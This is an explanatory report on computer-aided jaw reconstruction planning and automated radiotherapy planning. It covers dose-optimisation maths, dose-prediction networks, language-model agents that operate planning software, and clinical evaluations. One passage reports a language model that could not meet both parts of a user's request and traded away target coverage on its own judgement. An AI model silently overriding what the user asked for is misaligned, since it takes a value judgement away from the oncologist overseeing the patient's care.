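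A Canadian trial is designed to provide better evidence on healing. Tran, Turkdogan and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-centre, participant-blinded, randomized, 3-year study*, plan to enrol 420 patients at seven hospitals and check after a year whether their bones have joined. Each hospital must complete five computer-planned operations before its patients enter the trial. This should reduce the effect of inexperience on the results, though five operations may not be enough to remove it.

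### Is it worth the money?

Hagen and colleagues put the cost of planning at €2,500 to €8,000 per patient. If planning saves 77 minutes, it pays for itself when a minute in the operating room costs at least about €32 for the cheapest plan, or €104 for the most expensive. The hospital recovers that money only if it can use the time for other work or pay its staff for fewer hours.

*Virtual surgical planning has transformed jaw reconstruction* (August 2026), an opinion piece on InSight+, the Medical Journal of Australia's news site, calls for proof that the technique is worth paying for. It warns that patients could lose access without data to justify the investment. Funding is already uneven elsewhere. Tran and colleagues report that Canadian health authorities and US insurance plans differ on whether to adopt computer planning.

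There is a reasonable case for paying for computer planning now. Bollig and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which 14 of 18 cost analyses found that it saved money or made no overall difference to cost once they counted the shorter operations. If planning caused the whole difference in plate removals in the US study, it would also spare about one patient in 12 from having a plate or screws removed.

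The case for computer planning is weaker for a surgeon who already rebuilds many jaws quickly by hand, because Bollig and colleagues expect less experienced surgeons to save the most time. They also cite a study in which patients waited an average of 44 days for surgery with computer planning and 31 days without it. On current evidence, a busy hospital can justify paying for computer planning to shorten operations, provided that planning does not delay cancer surgery. Showing that planning improves healing would take a larger randomised trial.

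### When an algorithm makes the plan

If software replaced the human planner, surgeons would still use cutting guides and a plate prepared in advance, so much of the time saving should remain. The effect on healing is less certain, because healing may depend on where an experienced planner chose to place the cuts.

Faster planning might not bring surgery forward by much. In Groningen, the 33 patients with complete records waited a median of ten days after finishing their tests for the hospital to order the guides and plate. Manufacture took another six days. Planning sessions are already brief, so automation would shorten the wait substantially only if the delay came from scheduling them.

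Automation would also change how errors arise. Hagen and colleagues describe surgeons' planning meetings with engineers as slow, error-prone and sometimes hampered by poor communication. But the engineer may also notice a mistake that the surgeon has missed. If an algorithm replaces the engineer, the surgeon may be the only person to look at the plan. A faulty rule in the algorithm could also affect every patient with a similar jaw, rather than the one patient normally affected by a person's slip.

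Surgeons have used automated parts of a plan on patients, including the liver outlines and jaw implants described earlier, but they still decided what to cut. The Heidelberg planner and OsteoOpt++ propose how to arrange the bone, but nobody operated from those proposals in their developers' tests.

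## How does software design a radiotherapy plan?

Radiotherapy planning software works backwards, from the doses the radiation oncologist wants to the beam settings that come closest to producing them.

### Turning a dose into beam settings

The machine can vary the strength of the radiation across each beam, so the software divides the beam into small squares called beamlets. *OpenKBP* (Babier, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which reports a public contest in dose prediction, describes plans with nine beams spaced evenly around the patient and beamlets 5 mm wide. The software calculates how much dose one unit of each beamlet would give to each point in the body, and stores the results in a large table, D. If x is the list of beamlet strengths, the doses are

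d = Dx

In other words, the dose at a point is the sum of what all the beamlets contribute to it.

No choice of x gives the tumour its full dose and the tissue around it none. The software therefore gives each x a penalty:

F(x) = sum over all points of w × (error in Gy)²

The error at a tumour point is how far the dose falls below the prescription, and the error at an organ point is how far it exceeds the limit. The weight w sets how much the error at each point matters, and the program looks for the x with the lowest total.

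Suppose only two points matter, one in a tumour that needs 60 Gy and one in a salivary gland that should get no more than 20 Gy. Beam 1 crosses the gland on its way to the tumour, so each unit gives 1 Gy to each point. Each unit of beam 2 gives the tumour 1 Gy and the gland 0.2 Gy. Each beam is limited to 40 units to protect other tissue in its path.

tumour dose = x₁ + x₂

gland dose = x₁ + 0.2x₂

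Beam 2 does less harm to the gland, so the program runs it at 40 units, which gives the tumour 40 Gy and the gland 8 Gy. Beam 1 would need 20 units to bring the tumour up to 60 Gy, but the gland would then get 28 Gy. Holding the gland at 20 Gy allows beam 1 only 12 units, which leaves the tumour at 52 Gy. With equal weights, the lowest penalty is halfway between, at 16 units. Other weights give other plans:

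| Tumour weight | Gland weight | Beam 1 | Tumour dose | Gland dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14 units | 54 Gy | 22 Gy |
| 1 | 1 | 16 units | 56 Gy | 24 Gy |
| 3 | 1 | 18 units | 58 Gy | 26 Gy |
| 7 | 1 | 19 units | 59 Gy | 27 Gy |

Each plan is the best possible for its weights. Mathematics cannot determine which plan a patient should have, because the choice depends on how much extra risk of the cancer returning is worth accepting for a better chance of avoiding a dry mouth. The weights express this medical value judgement as numbers.

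Planners rarely get the plan they want at the first attempt. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, explain that users of Eclipse, a widely used commercial planning program, usually have to enter a lower organ dose than they want. The squared penalty is weak once the dose is close to the goal. In the example with equal weights, the planner would have to enter 12 Gy to bring the gland's dose down to 20 Gy, and the tumour dose would fall to 52 Gy. Gao, Diallo and colleagues (2025), in *Automating RT Planning at Scale*, say a plan usually takes three to six hours of work, spread over one to five days.

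### Reading dose-volume figures

An organ contains too many points to check one by one, so planners use a dose-volume histogram, a curve that shows, for each dose, what share of a structure receives at least that much. D95% is the dose that at least 95% of the structure receives, so if a target's D95% is 58 Gy, 95% of its volume gets 58 Gy or more. V95% is the share of the structure that receives at least 95% of the prescribed dose.

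A single dose figure can miss a serious underdose. If 96 of a target's 100 points receive 60 Gy and the other four receive 30 Gy, D95% is still the full 60 Gy. D99% is 30 Gy, which reveals the underdose, but neither figure shows where the four points are.

The most useful dose measure also depends on the organ. Damage at one level of the spinal cord can affect everything below it, so planners limit the dose to the part that receives the most. A salivary gland can still make saliva after losing some of its tissue, so they limit its average dose. *OpenKBP-Opt* (Babier, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) limits the dose to 45 Gy for the most heavily irradiated 0.1 cubic centimetres of the cord, and to an average of 26 Gy for each parotid, the large salivary gland in front of the ear. It also requires a D99% of at least 66.5 Gy for the planning target volume prescribed 70 Gy. A planning target volume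 adds a few millimetres around the clinical target volume to allow for small errors in position.

The contest's reference plans met the spinal cord dose limit in 95.5% of patients but the left parotid limit in only 30.6%. Planners often let a parotid exceed its limit when it lies against the target.

### Predicting what is achievable

Knowledge-based planning uses past patients' plans to estimate how low an organ's dose can go. A planner who doesn't know this may stop too early, or spend hours on a goal that the patient's anatomy rules out. In older versions of this method, the program measures features such as how much of a gland overlaps the target, and learns from earlier plans how they relate to the gland's dose-volume curve. It then predicts a range of curves for the new patient, and the planner sets the goals from that range. If half of a parotid lay inside the target, for example,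 the program would predict a high dose and the planner would not aim for 26 Gy.

RapidPlan, from the radiotherapy company Varian, works this way inside Eclipse. Gao and colleagues note that it mainly supplies the goals and that people still do much of the other work. A curve also doesn't show where in the organ the dose falls, so two quite different plans can match the same prediction.

Newer software predicts the dose at every point. The networks in the OpenKBP contest were based on U-Net, described earlier, or on two other designs. They learn from existing plans how to use a CT scan and its contours to give each point a dose instead of a label. A trained network can predict a dose in about 0.2 seconds, according to Gao and colleagues, while a typical head and neck planning run takes about 20 minutes.

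The OpenKBP contest gave every team the same data from 340 head and neck patients, 200 of them for training and 100 for the final test. Twenty-eight teams finished. Before the contest, most groups had tested their networks on private data, which made their results hard to compare.

### From a predicted dose to a deliverable plan

A predicted dose contains no beam settings, and there may be no settings that could produce it. Dose mimicking searches for settings, x, whose dose, Dx, comes as close to the prediction as the machine allows.

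The version in OpenKBP-Opt reduces the predicted dose to as many as 107 summary figures, such as the average dose to each parotid, rather than comparing doses point by point. It penalises the new plan for each figure that is worse than predicted. It also rewards figures that are better than predicted, but with a weight of only 0.0001, so matching all the predicted figures takes priority over improving on any of them.

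Babier and colleagues combined 19 of the contest's networks with four mimicking methods and made 7,600 plans for the 100 test patients. The method that met the most dose goals met 72.9% of them on average, compared with 69.7% for the reference plans. But it met the goal for the highest-dose target in only 37.2% of cases, compared with 64.0% for the reference plans. Its overall percentage was higher because it met more of the goals for sparing organs, and every goal counts equally, whether it is for sparing the voice box or fully treating the tumour.

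The best single combination met 77.0% of the goals overall and 66.0% of those for the highest-dose target. Its network ranked only 16th for accuracy in predicting doses, so a dose-prediction contest is not a reliable way to find the network that leads to the best plans.

The same paper proves that every plan made by these mimicking methods is also the best plan under an ordinary weighted formula, for some set of weights. A planner can start from those weights and adjust them. Copying a predicted dose therefore still involves the value judgement of choosing weights, but they come from old plans instead of from a doctor thinking about this patient.

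### Scripts that adjust the goals

Software can also imitate the planner's routine. The system in Gao and colleagues' paper outlines the organs, takes its first goals from RapidPlan for head and neck cases, and makes a plan in Eclipse. A script then scores the plan against a list of dose goals, reads seven points from each organ's dose-volume curve, and sets new goals a little beyond what the plan has achieved. It repeats this until the score stops improving. The process takes six minutes to an hour. If the script reads the curves from a predicted dose instead, the same loop turns the prediction into a deliverable plan.

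Gao and colleagues used the system to make training data. They released 3,730 plans for 1,622 past patients with head and neck or lung cancer, about ten times as many plans as OpenKBP had. A 2025 contest run with the American Association of Physicists in Medicine was based on these plans, and networks had to handle two parts of the body, varying prescriptions and different beam arrangements. The winner's average error was 18% lower than that of the organisers' example network.

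The quality of the training plans is less clear. In the paper's dose-volume curves for two typical head and neck patients, the automated plans spread the dose more evenly over the target than the clinical plans did. Gao and colleagues, most of whom work for Varian or its parent company Siemens Healthineers, say this doesn't establish that their plans are better, because the clinical planners may have followed different guidelines. Their claim that automation removes human bias goes too far, since people chose the score that the script maximises.

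### Planning for errors in position and density

The patient never lies exactly as on the planning scan, and the scan never gives exactly the right tissue densities, but the formula d = Dx assumes both. For X-rays, the few extra millimetres in the planning target volume usually compensate for these errors, because a small shift in the patient's position leaves the dose pattern much the same.

Errors in tissue density or alignment affect a proton dose more than an X-ray dose. A proton beam releases most of its energy just before it stops, and the depth at which it stops depends on the tissue it passes through. For example, a beam may need to stop at the far edge of a target, 100 mm deep. If the tissue is 3% denser than the value used in the plan, the beam stops about 3 mm short and part of the target gets too little dose. If the tissue is 3% less dense, the beam goes about 3 mm too far, perhaps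 into the brainstem. The same error would change an X-ray dose at that depth by only a per cent or two. A small sideways shift can also change the stopping depth by putting bone or an air-filled sinus in the beam's path, so a fixed margin is not enough.

Robust optimisation builds these errors into the search. The software makes a separate table D for each error it wants to guard against, and calculates the penalty under all of them. In the strictest version, it then minimises the worst result:

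robust penalty = the largest of F(D₁x), F(D₂x), F(D₃x), …

If one plan has a penalty of 10 when all goes well and 90 in the worst case, while another has penalties of 20 and 35, ordinary optimisation picks the first and robust optimisation picks the second. The second plan is slightly worse for the patient when all goes well, but it gives better protection in the worst case.

Robust optimisation takes more computing time. Testing seven positions (the planned one and a shift in each of six directions), each with the density as measured, too high and too low, takes 21 tables instead of one. Wang, Xiao and Chang (2026), in *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy*, call robust optimisation critical for clinically acceptable proton plans, but their own system leaves it out, and they name the computation it requires as a major obstacle.

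### Language models that operate planning software

Since 2024, researchers have tried using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to carry out the planner's routine. The model reads the dose figures, decides which goals or weights to change, and reruns the planning program. An early system in *Automated radiotherapy treatment planning guided by GPT-4Vision* (2024) learned from a description of the clinical requirements and three approved plans. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes a similar test with five example cases, in which two models took an average of 16.3 and 9.8 minutes to optimise a cervical cancer plan. For privacy, hospitals may prefer models that run on their own computers. In *Large Language Model Agents for Automated Radiotherapy Planning*, letting such a model look up stored information raised its final plan score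 by 11.8%.

At Duke University, Yang and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Eclipse and had it replan 20 past head and neck cases without example plans. The model received each physician's dose goals and written guidance on how the optimiser behaves. In one case, it lowered the goal for the jawbone to 58 Gy. The dose stayed near 70 Gy while the penalty rose sharply, so the model relaxed the goal to protect the target. That plan took less than five minutes. The table shows average doses in Gy across the 20 patients.

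| Measure | Clinical plan | Model with guidance | Model without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left parotid, median dose | 22.7 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
| Pharynx, median dose | 47.5 | 39.9 | 49.2 |
| Brainstem, highest dose | 22.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Spinal cord plus 5 mm, highest dose | 44.9 | 44.5 | 48.9 |

The model performed well with the researchers' written guidance and clearly worse without it, so much of its skill came from that guidance. Its lower parotid doses also reflect different priorities as well as skill. When a parotid overlapped the target, physicians sometimes set no specific dose and asked for it to be as low as possible. The human planners then put other organs first, while the model kept adjusting the plan to spare the parotid. The researchers did not ask oncologists which plan they would rather use.

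The system that Wang and colleagues built in San Diego takes instructions in ordinary language. A first program, trained by trial and error, makes five proton plans for a patient. The user can then type a request, such as to spare the right parotid, and a language model trained on 42 worked examples compares the plans and suggests new goals, which the user must confirm. The researchers tested the system on eight plans from five past patients. In one case, it cut the average dose to the right parotid from 28.8 Gy to 21.1 Gy with almost no loss of target coverage, while the same model without training on the examples cut it only to 26.0 Gy.

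The trained model could not fully meet another request, for a lower dose to the left parotid and better coverage of the target. It cut the parotid dose from 30.7 Gy to 21.8 Gy, but coverage got slightly worse. Wang and colleagues consider this a worthwhile trade-off, and many oncologists might agree, but the user had asked for both improvements. When a model settles such a conflict, it chooses the weights, and the oncologist needs to see that it has done so.

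*RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, which used 60 OpenKBP patients, each with ten different predicted doses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the 12 weights for dose mimicking. A full optimisation takes minutes, so the model could run only three per case, but a second program gave it quick estimates of how good a set of weights would be. A plan's score was the average amount, in Gy, by which it missed its ten dose goals.

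Compared with setting every weight to 1, the language model reduced the average miss by 0.61 Gy. The best conventional search method reduced it by 0.23 Gy with the same number of attempts, and by 0.65 Gy with 16 full optimisations. Giving another conventional method more of the quick estimates raised its gain from 0.16 to 0.48 Gy, so much of the language model's advantage was that it needed fewer tries. The language model also raised the share of plans that met every goal from 13.0% to 20.5%, compared with 15.0% for the reference plans. The score counts 1 Gy too much in a parotid the same as 1 Gy too little in a tumour, but few oncologists would consider these equally important. Miao and colleagues present the results as gains on a benchmark, not as evidence of benefit to patients.

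None of these studies reports treating a patient with a plan made by a language model. Many clinics already use knowledge-based planning, but *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) finds that routine use still relies on simple methods, while the more advanced ones are used mostly in the large academic hospitals that built them.

### What the software inherits

Dose-prediction networks reproduce the habits in past plans, just as a network trained on surgeons' jaw plans would. Suppose a hospital's planners have usually stopped at 35 Gy for the parotid nearest the tumour, although another hour's work would have brought it down to 28 Gy. The network will predict 35 Gy for the next patient, and a program that optimises the plan to mimic that prediction will gain almost nothing in its score by going lower. The 35 Gy comes from the planners' habit, but it looks like a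 limit set by the patient's anatomy.

The OpenKBP data show how one hospital's planning habits can spread to doses for patients scanned elsewhere. The organisers trained software on 217 plans from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, then used it to generate reference doses for the contest's 340 patients, whose scans came from other institutions. The teams trained their networks to reproduce those doses. Miao and colleagues call them the expert reference, but no expert planned them, so a network that matches them perfectly has learned to imitate software trained on one hospital's plans.

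Mimicking can undo some of this. The plans in OpenKBP-Opt were significantly better than the predictions they started from on 18 of 23 dose measures, including every measure for healthy organs. Mimicking helps when the optimiser can improve one part of the plan without making another worse, but it largely keeps the old balance between treating the tumour and sparing the organs.

Plans collected from many hospitals can be inconsistent. Gao and colleagues found that the number of organs outlined per patient ranged from 2 to 24, and a planner may not have tried to spare an organ that nobody outlined. Some plans were more than ten years old and fell short of what current machines can do. Gao and colleagues removed these inconsistencies by replanning every patient with one script, but this applied a single set of priorities to everyone. They suggest writing several scorecards to reflect the preferences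 of different clinics.

The training plans also limit which patients the software suits. All 217 Toronto patients had throat cancer and a prescription of 70 Gy. Mrs Novak has had her tumour removed and her jaw rebuilt, and she would receive 66 Gy under the protocol described earlier. A network trained on the Toronto plans would still produce a complete and plausible-looking dose for her, and nothing in that dose would show that the network had not been trained on patients like her.

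## How have automated radiotherapy plans performed in clinics?

Oncologists who review automated radiotherapy plans usually judge them fit to use, and hospitals in Toronto and California have made them part of routine care. In most comparisons, the automated plans spared healthy organs about as well as plans made by people, or somewhat better. Researchers have mainly compared doses and reviewers' opinions, so it remains unclear whether patients did better.

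### Toronto: from simulation to real patients

Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, describes the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto as probably the first hospital to treat patients with AI-made plans. Its researchers started with prostate cancer, where the target is compact and has fewer sensitive organs beside it than a head or neck tumour. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (2021), McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues tested a random forest, an older type of machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many simple decision trees. The software searched the records of 99 past patients for those whose scans and contours most resembled the new patient's, then worked out a treatment from their plans, according to the hospital's parent network (UHN, 2021).

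For each patient, an oncologist compared the software's plan with one that a radiation therapist had made in the usual way. Without knowing which was which, the oncologist rated both for acceptability and picked one. The first 50 patients had already been treated, so the choice did not affect their care. The next 50 were about to start treatment, and the oncologist's choice decided which plan the hospital would use.

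The first two rows of the table come from Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* The third comes from UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), which summarises a talk by Alejandro Berlin, an oncologist on the team.

| | Patients already treated | Patients about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Software plan rated acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Software plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% |
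| Software plan chosen when it was the better of the two | 92% | 71% |

The median time for the whole planning process also fell, from 118 hours to 47. Berlin said the planning work itself took about 60 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the software, so most of the 71 hours saved must have been time when nobody was working on the plan.

### Why oncologists chose the software less often

The drop from 83% to 61% has become a standard warning about testing medical AI on old cases, but its cause is uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain it. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports a p-value of 0.02, meaning a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in 50 if the oncologists' preferences had stayed the same.

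The software's plans do not seem to have got worse either. Their acceptability fell by only six points, and Berlin reported that the software produced the better plan in about 80% of cases in both phases.

Tom Purdie, the study's senior author, told Borfitz that when the two plans were of similar quality, oncologists seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. That may explain part of the drop. But oncologists also chose the software's plan less often when it was clearly better, as the last row of the table shows. The percentages imply that when the software's plan was not the better one, the share of oncologists' choices going to it fell from roughly half to roughly a fifth, so the fall was of similar size whether or not the two plans were close.

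The reviewers also changed, from seven oncologists in the first phase to nine in the second, and individual preferences can differ sharply. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, two oncologists almost never preferred the automated plans, while the other two often did. Suppose the nine in Toronto were the original seven plus two newcomers, each reviewing an equal share of the patients. If the newcomers had never picked the software's plan and the others had still picked it 83% of the time, the overall figure would have been 65%. Under this extreme assumption, the change of reviewers would explain most of the drop from 83% to 61%.

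McIntosh and colleagues concluded instead, in a passage Ridley quotes, that the main cause was that treating physicians perceived the plans differently once a patient's care depended on the choice. Berlin added that oncologists tended to think a person had made the plan they selected, even when the software had made it. They could still guess who had made each plan with the labels hidden, and some may have picked whichever looked more like a colleague's work.

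It is less clear whether the oncologists were wrong. Berlin called their choices a human misjudgement in the talk, but an oncologist about to treat a man may remember something that a plan's scores leave out, such as an existing bowel problem, and has less reason to think of it once treatment is over. Settling this would require comparing the patients' outcomes. Either way, a hospital should expect its doctors to use a new planning program less often than its results on old cases suggest.

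The reluctance in Toronto faded after the study, when the hospital offered software plans for more than 100 further patients and oncologists chose them about 80% of the time. The plans appeared inside the planning program that staff already used, so they could judge them in the usual way. According to UHN, building the software took about six months, but getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch, the company that makes the planning program.

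### Stanford: ten head and neck cases, then a thousand

Head and neck cancer is a harder test of automated planning, and the largest study of it comes from Stanford. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that the hospital wrote and has used since April 2020. In volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT), the machine treats the patient continuously as it rotates around them, changing the beam's shape as it moves.

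The program starts once a physician has approved the contours. In under five minutes it places the beams and sets its first goals, which a planner then checks along with the beams. Next it makes a rough plan to cover the target, without trying to spare any organs. A learned model predicts doses from the patient's anatomy and this rough plan, and the program uses the predictions to set goals suited to the patient. It then optimises the real plan up to five times, adjusting the goals and correcting spots where the dose is too high or too low. This takes 50 to 60 minutes on an ordinary workstation, or 15 to 20 with a graphics processor.

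Before launch, the team used the program to replan ten past patients. Five oncologists then reviewed the ten automated plans and the ten manual ones without knowing which were which. They rated the automated plans acceptable in 47 of 50 reviews (94%) and the manual plans in 43 of 50 (86%). A majority preferred the automated plan for seven patients and the manual plan for two, and the remaining case was a tie.

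A difference of four verdicts is small, particularly as all 50 verdicts concern the same ten patients. Stanford had already treated patients with the manual plans, yet its own oncologists rejected them in one out of seven verdicts when they did not know where the plans came from. A reviewer's rejection therefore does not prove that a plan is dangerous.

The second part of the study compared 500 manual plans from January 2017 to March 2020 with 500 automated ones from the following three years. Target coverage was similar in both groups. The table lists some of the average doses in Gy.

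| Organ and measure | Manual plans | Automated plans |
|---|---|---|
| Parotid on the tumour's side, mean dose | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Opposite parotid, mean dose | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Opposite submandibular gland (a salivary gland under the jaw), mean dose | 38.9 | 34.7 |
| Mouth, mean dose | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| Brainstem, highest dose | 29.8 | 26.2 |
| Spinal cord, highest dose | 30.8 | 28.7 |
| Pharynx, mean dose | 37.7 | 36.7 |
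| Oesophagus, mean dose | 15.9 | 16.7 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. The others are statistically significant, including the 3.9 Gy reduction (before rounding) for the parotid on the tumour's side. The dose to that gland varies widely between patients, with a standard deviation of about 17 Gy in each group, so the true average reduction could plausibly be from about 2 to 6 Gy.

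Of the studies here, the one by Kovalchuk and colleagues is closest to Mrs Novak's situation. About a fifth of the automated plans were for mouth cancers, and one of the standard prescriptions was 66 Gy in 33 sessions, the schedule for a close margin. But they pooled their dose results across all types of head and neck cancer, so the averages may not apply to a patient with a rebuilt jaw.

### The trouble with before and after

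As in the before-and-after comparisons of jaw surgery, more had changed at Stanford than the planning method. Cancers of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth, made up 35% of the manual group and 28% of the automated one. If, for example, the opposite parotid received an average of 25 Gy in patients with those cancers and 17 Gy in everyone else, this change alone would lower the overall average by about 0.6 Gy, more than a third of the 1.5 Gy reduction that Kovalchuk and colleagues report for that gland. Salivary gland tumours also rose from 8% of patients to 11%, which may have made the automated plans look worse, because treating these tumours often means giving a high dose to the gland on that side.

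Oncologists may also have set stricter goals for the salivary glands by 2022 than in 2017, and planners working by hand might have met them. The automated group could have had fewer hard cases, too. For example, the program works poorly for patients who have had radiation before. If planners made those patients' plans by hand after 2020, these difficult cases would count against the manual group and be missing from the automated one.

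Each of the ten validation patients had both kinds of plan, so a change in the type of patient can't explain the differences between the plans. The automated plans lowered the mean dose to the parotid on the tumour's side by 4.8 Gy and to the opposite one by 2.2 Gy. These results are similar to those of the larger comparison, so the program probably caused a good part of the difference there.

Planners and physicians reviewed the automated plans before use and may have adjusted some by hand. The 500 plans include any adjusted versions, so the study measures what Stanford's staff achieved with the program rather than what the program can do alone. Kovalchuk and colleagues also warn against comparing the two groups directly. A head and neck trial, listed by Veeva as *A randomized evaluation of machine learning assisted radiation treatment planning*, assigns patients at random instead.

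### Does a lower dose mean a better result?

The parotid dose is a reasonable proxy for dry mouth. A hospital can get the dose from a plan as soon as the plan is finished, whereas measuring dry mouth takes months of follow-up.

The benefit of a 3.9 Gy reduction depends on the dose the gland would otherwise receive. A gland whose dose falls from 28 Gy to 24 Gy drops below the 26 Gy limit and may keep a useful amount of its function, but one whose dose falls from 60 Gy to 56 Gy will probably stop working either way. The average reduction doesn't show how many patients were in each situation, and the average dose in the automated plans, 30 Gy, was still above the limit.

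These are also planned doses, and the doses patients receive may differ. Over six or seven weeks of treatment, many patients lose weight, and their glands can shrink and shift towards the high-dose area. The automated plans also needed slightly more machine output, averaging 667 units per session compared with 643. The difference may be due to chance, but it could mean the beams had more intricate shapes, which are harder to deliver exactly.

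Kovalchuk and colleagues say that the clinical benefit is unknown. They did not collect data on side effects, so their study can't show how many patients at Stanford avoided a dry mouth. Still, less radiation to nearly every organ, with the same dose to the tumour, is more likely to help than to harm.

### Results vary with the site of the tumour

In a 2022 paper summarised by Kovalchuk and colleagues, Jaworski and colleagues built a planning program from 668 past head and neck plans and tested it on 52 cases. Reviewers judged 86% of the plans safe to use unchanged, asked for minor revisions to 10%, and either asked for major revisions to the remaining 4% or rejected them. A program can have good average results for head and neck cases and still work badly for some groups of patients.

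Every plan passed without changes for cancers of the oropharynx, the voice box and the lowest part of the throat, and for cancers in the neck nodes that were linked to human papillomavirus but had no identifiable original tumour. Reviewers called for major changes more often when the cancer was in the sinuses, behind the nose or in the skin, or when the original tumour could not be found and the cancer in the nodes showed no sign of the virus.

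Some of the major changes were meant to remove hot spots outside the target and others to improve the target's coverage, and both can matter to the patient. Anatomy probably explains part of the pattern, since the optic nerves and brainstem lie close to the sinuses and the space behind the nose. Skin cancers can also appear almost anywhere on the head, which makes each case less like those a program has learned from.

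The 52 cases were spread over at least eight groups, so each group had only a handful of patients, and the perfect record for the voice box may rest on very few plans. The pattern still gives hospitals a reason to ask for results by tumour site before they buy a program, because a hospital that treats many sinus cancers could do much worse than 86%.

### The Radiation Planning Assistant and its reviewers

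MD Anderson's Radiation Planning Assistant, the web service for short-staffed clinics, has had more outside reviewers than any other system described here. In an early blinded review, which Kovalchuk and colleagues also summarise, 14 head and neck specialists assessed plans for 50 patients. They found 88% of the automated plans usable, compared with 78% of the manual plans that clinics had used. They preferred the automated plan or had no preference in 72% of comparisons, and preferred the manual plan or had no preference in 52%. Assuming every reviewer answered, they preferred the automated plan in 48% of comparisons and the manual plan in 28%, and had no preference in 24%.

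Court and colleagues later recruited 31 radiation oncologists from 16 institutions in six countries. At least three of them reviewed each of 75 cases for every type of cancer, following their own clinical practice instead of a shared guideline. For head and neck cancer they gave these verdicts:

| Output | Usable as is | Usable as is or after minor edits |
|---|---|---|
| Contours of healthy organs | 89% | 97% |
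| Lymph node targets | 40% | 93% |
| Complete treatment plan | 87% | 96% |

The software's contours were weakest for the lymph node targets, most of which needed at least a small correction. Among the healthy organs, every jaw contour passed unedited, but only 49% passed for the optic chiasm, the small structure where the two optic nerves cross. Court and colleagues expected some editing of the targets, particularly near the tumour, which the software could not outline.

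The reviewers' preferences affected the plan scores too. One oncologist would have used only 40% of the head and neck plans without changes, while the others would have used 76% to 96%. The time a clinic saved would depend on how often its oncologists accepted plans unchanged.

A member of the development team hosted most of the reviews online, and the reviewers had no human plans for comparison. Both factors could have made the reviewers more generous. The earlier blinded review was a fairer test in that respect, and its figure for the automated plans was almost the same.

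The service did best on complex plans for cervical cancer, 99% of which reviewers would have used unchanged. For breast cancer after a mastectomy, they would have used 44% of plans unchanged, or 91% if minor edits were allowed. Court and colleagues also cite the drop in Toronto as a reason not to assume that high review scores will carry over to a working clinic.

### ARCHERY: plans for real patients that nobody used

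*ARCHERY* (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023) set out the protocol for the next test of the service, in the kind of country it was built for. The study took place at six public hospitals: two in India, two in South Africa, one in Jordan and one in Malaysia. More than 1,000 patients with cancers of the cervix, prostate, or head and neck took part.

ARCHERY was a shadow study, in which the software made plans for real patients but the hospitals treated them using the usual human plans. The local teams never saw the results of the automated plans. The study's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), confirms that patients were not followed up because they did not receive the treatment under test.

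People also still did some of the planning. According to the registry, they contoured the gross tumour volume by hand before the scan went to the software, and the protocol gives head and neck cancer as an example. The software then outlined the areas at risk of unseen spread and the healthy organs, and designed the beams. In prostate cases, the software also outlined the target, which is the prostate itself, with or without the glands behind it.

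In other respects ARCHERY was stricter than ordinary use. The software planned from its own contours, although the service normally requires a physician to correct them first. Two experienced oncologists scored the contours independently, and a third settled disagreements. A separate check compared the doses with preset limits. A plan passed only if both its contours and doses were acceptable, though it could still need minor edits.

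The first results came out in mid-2026. A University College London announcement carried by ecancer reports that the software planned to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases. Planning took just over an hour, according to Ajay Aggarwal, the chief investigator. The team presented the results at a conference in Stockholm, and King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) calls them "pre-publication".

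The announcement describes 85% as good enough for routine use, but the protocol gives 95% as the expected share of acceptable plans and states that clinicians would be unlikely to accept a rate of, say, 80%. Against the 95% expectation, the cervical results are a success and the prostate results fall short, with about one plan in seven failing.

But nobody scored the human plans in the same way, so we don't know how many of them would have failed. Reviewers accepted only 86% of the manual plans at Stanford and 78% in the early review of the Radiation Planning Assistant. Prostate plans are simpler than the plans in those two reviews, so human planners might do better on them, but a 15% failure rate could still be ordinary.

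The head and neck results matter most for this report. In June the team promised them for later in 2026, but web and news searches in early December did not find them. Recruitment had ended by December 2025, so a shortage of patients is not the reason. The head and neck score will probably depend mainly on the lymph node targets. Most plans should pass if the panel treats the small corrections that Court and colleagues' reviewers wanted as minor edits, but the score could fall well below the one for the cervix if the panel counts many of them as major.

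Even a very good result from the study would not cover Mrs Novak, who has mouth cancer, has had surgery and has a titanium plate in her jaw. ARCHERY's head and neck group was limited to cancers of the throat, the voice box and the space behind the nose. It excluded anyone who needed radiotherapy after surgery to remove the tumour and, since 2025, has also excluded patients with non-dental metal implants in the treatment area.

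### Faster planning where staff are scarce

The strongest argument for automated planning is that it could help people who currently get no radiotherapy. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, only 10% of patients in low-income countries and 40% in middle-income countries have access to it. An oncologist can spend two to three hours outlining one patient's targets and organs, and designing the beams can take up to another half day. Where few people are trained to do this work, backlogs form. Preparation that typically takes up to four weeks in a rich country can take 12 in a poorer one, and a tumour can grow considerably in that time.

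Software that drafts a plan in an hour would let the same oncologists and physicists prepare treatment for more patients. The ARCHERY team intends to offer the service to public hospitals in poorer countries on a not-for-profit basis. Clinics use it through a website, so they do not have to buy the planning program behind it, but each clinic still needs its own planning program to check the doses for its treatment machine.

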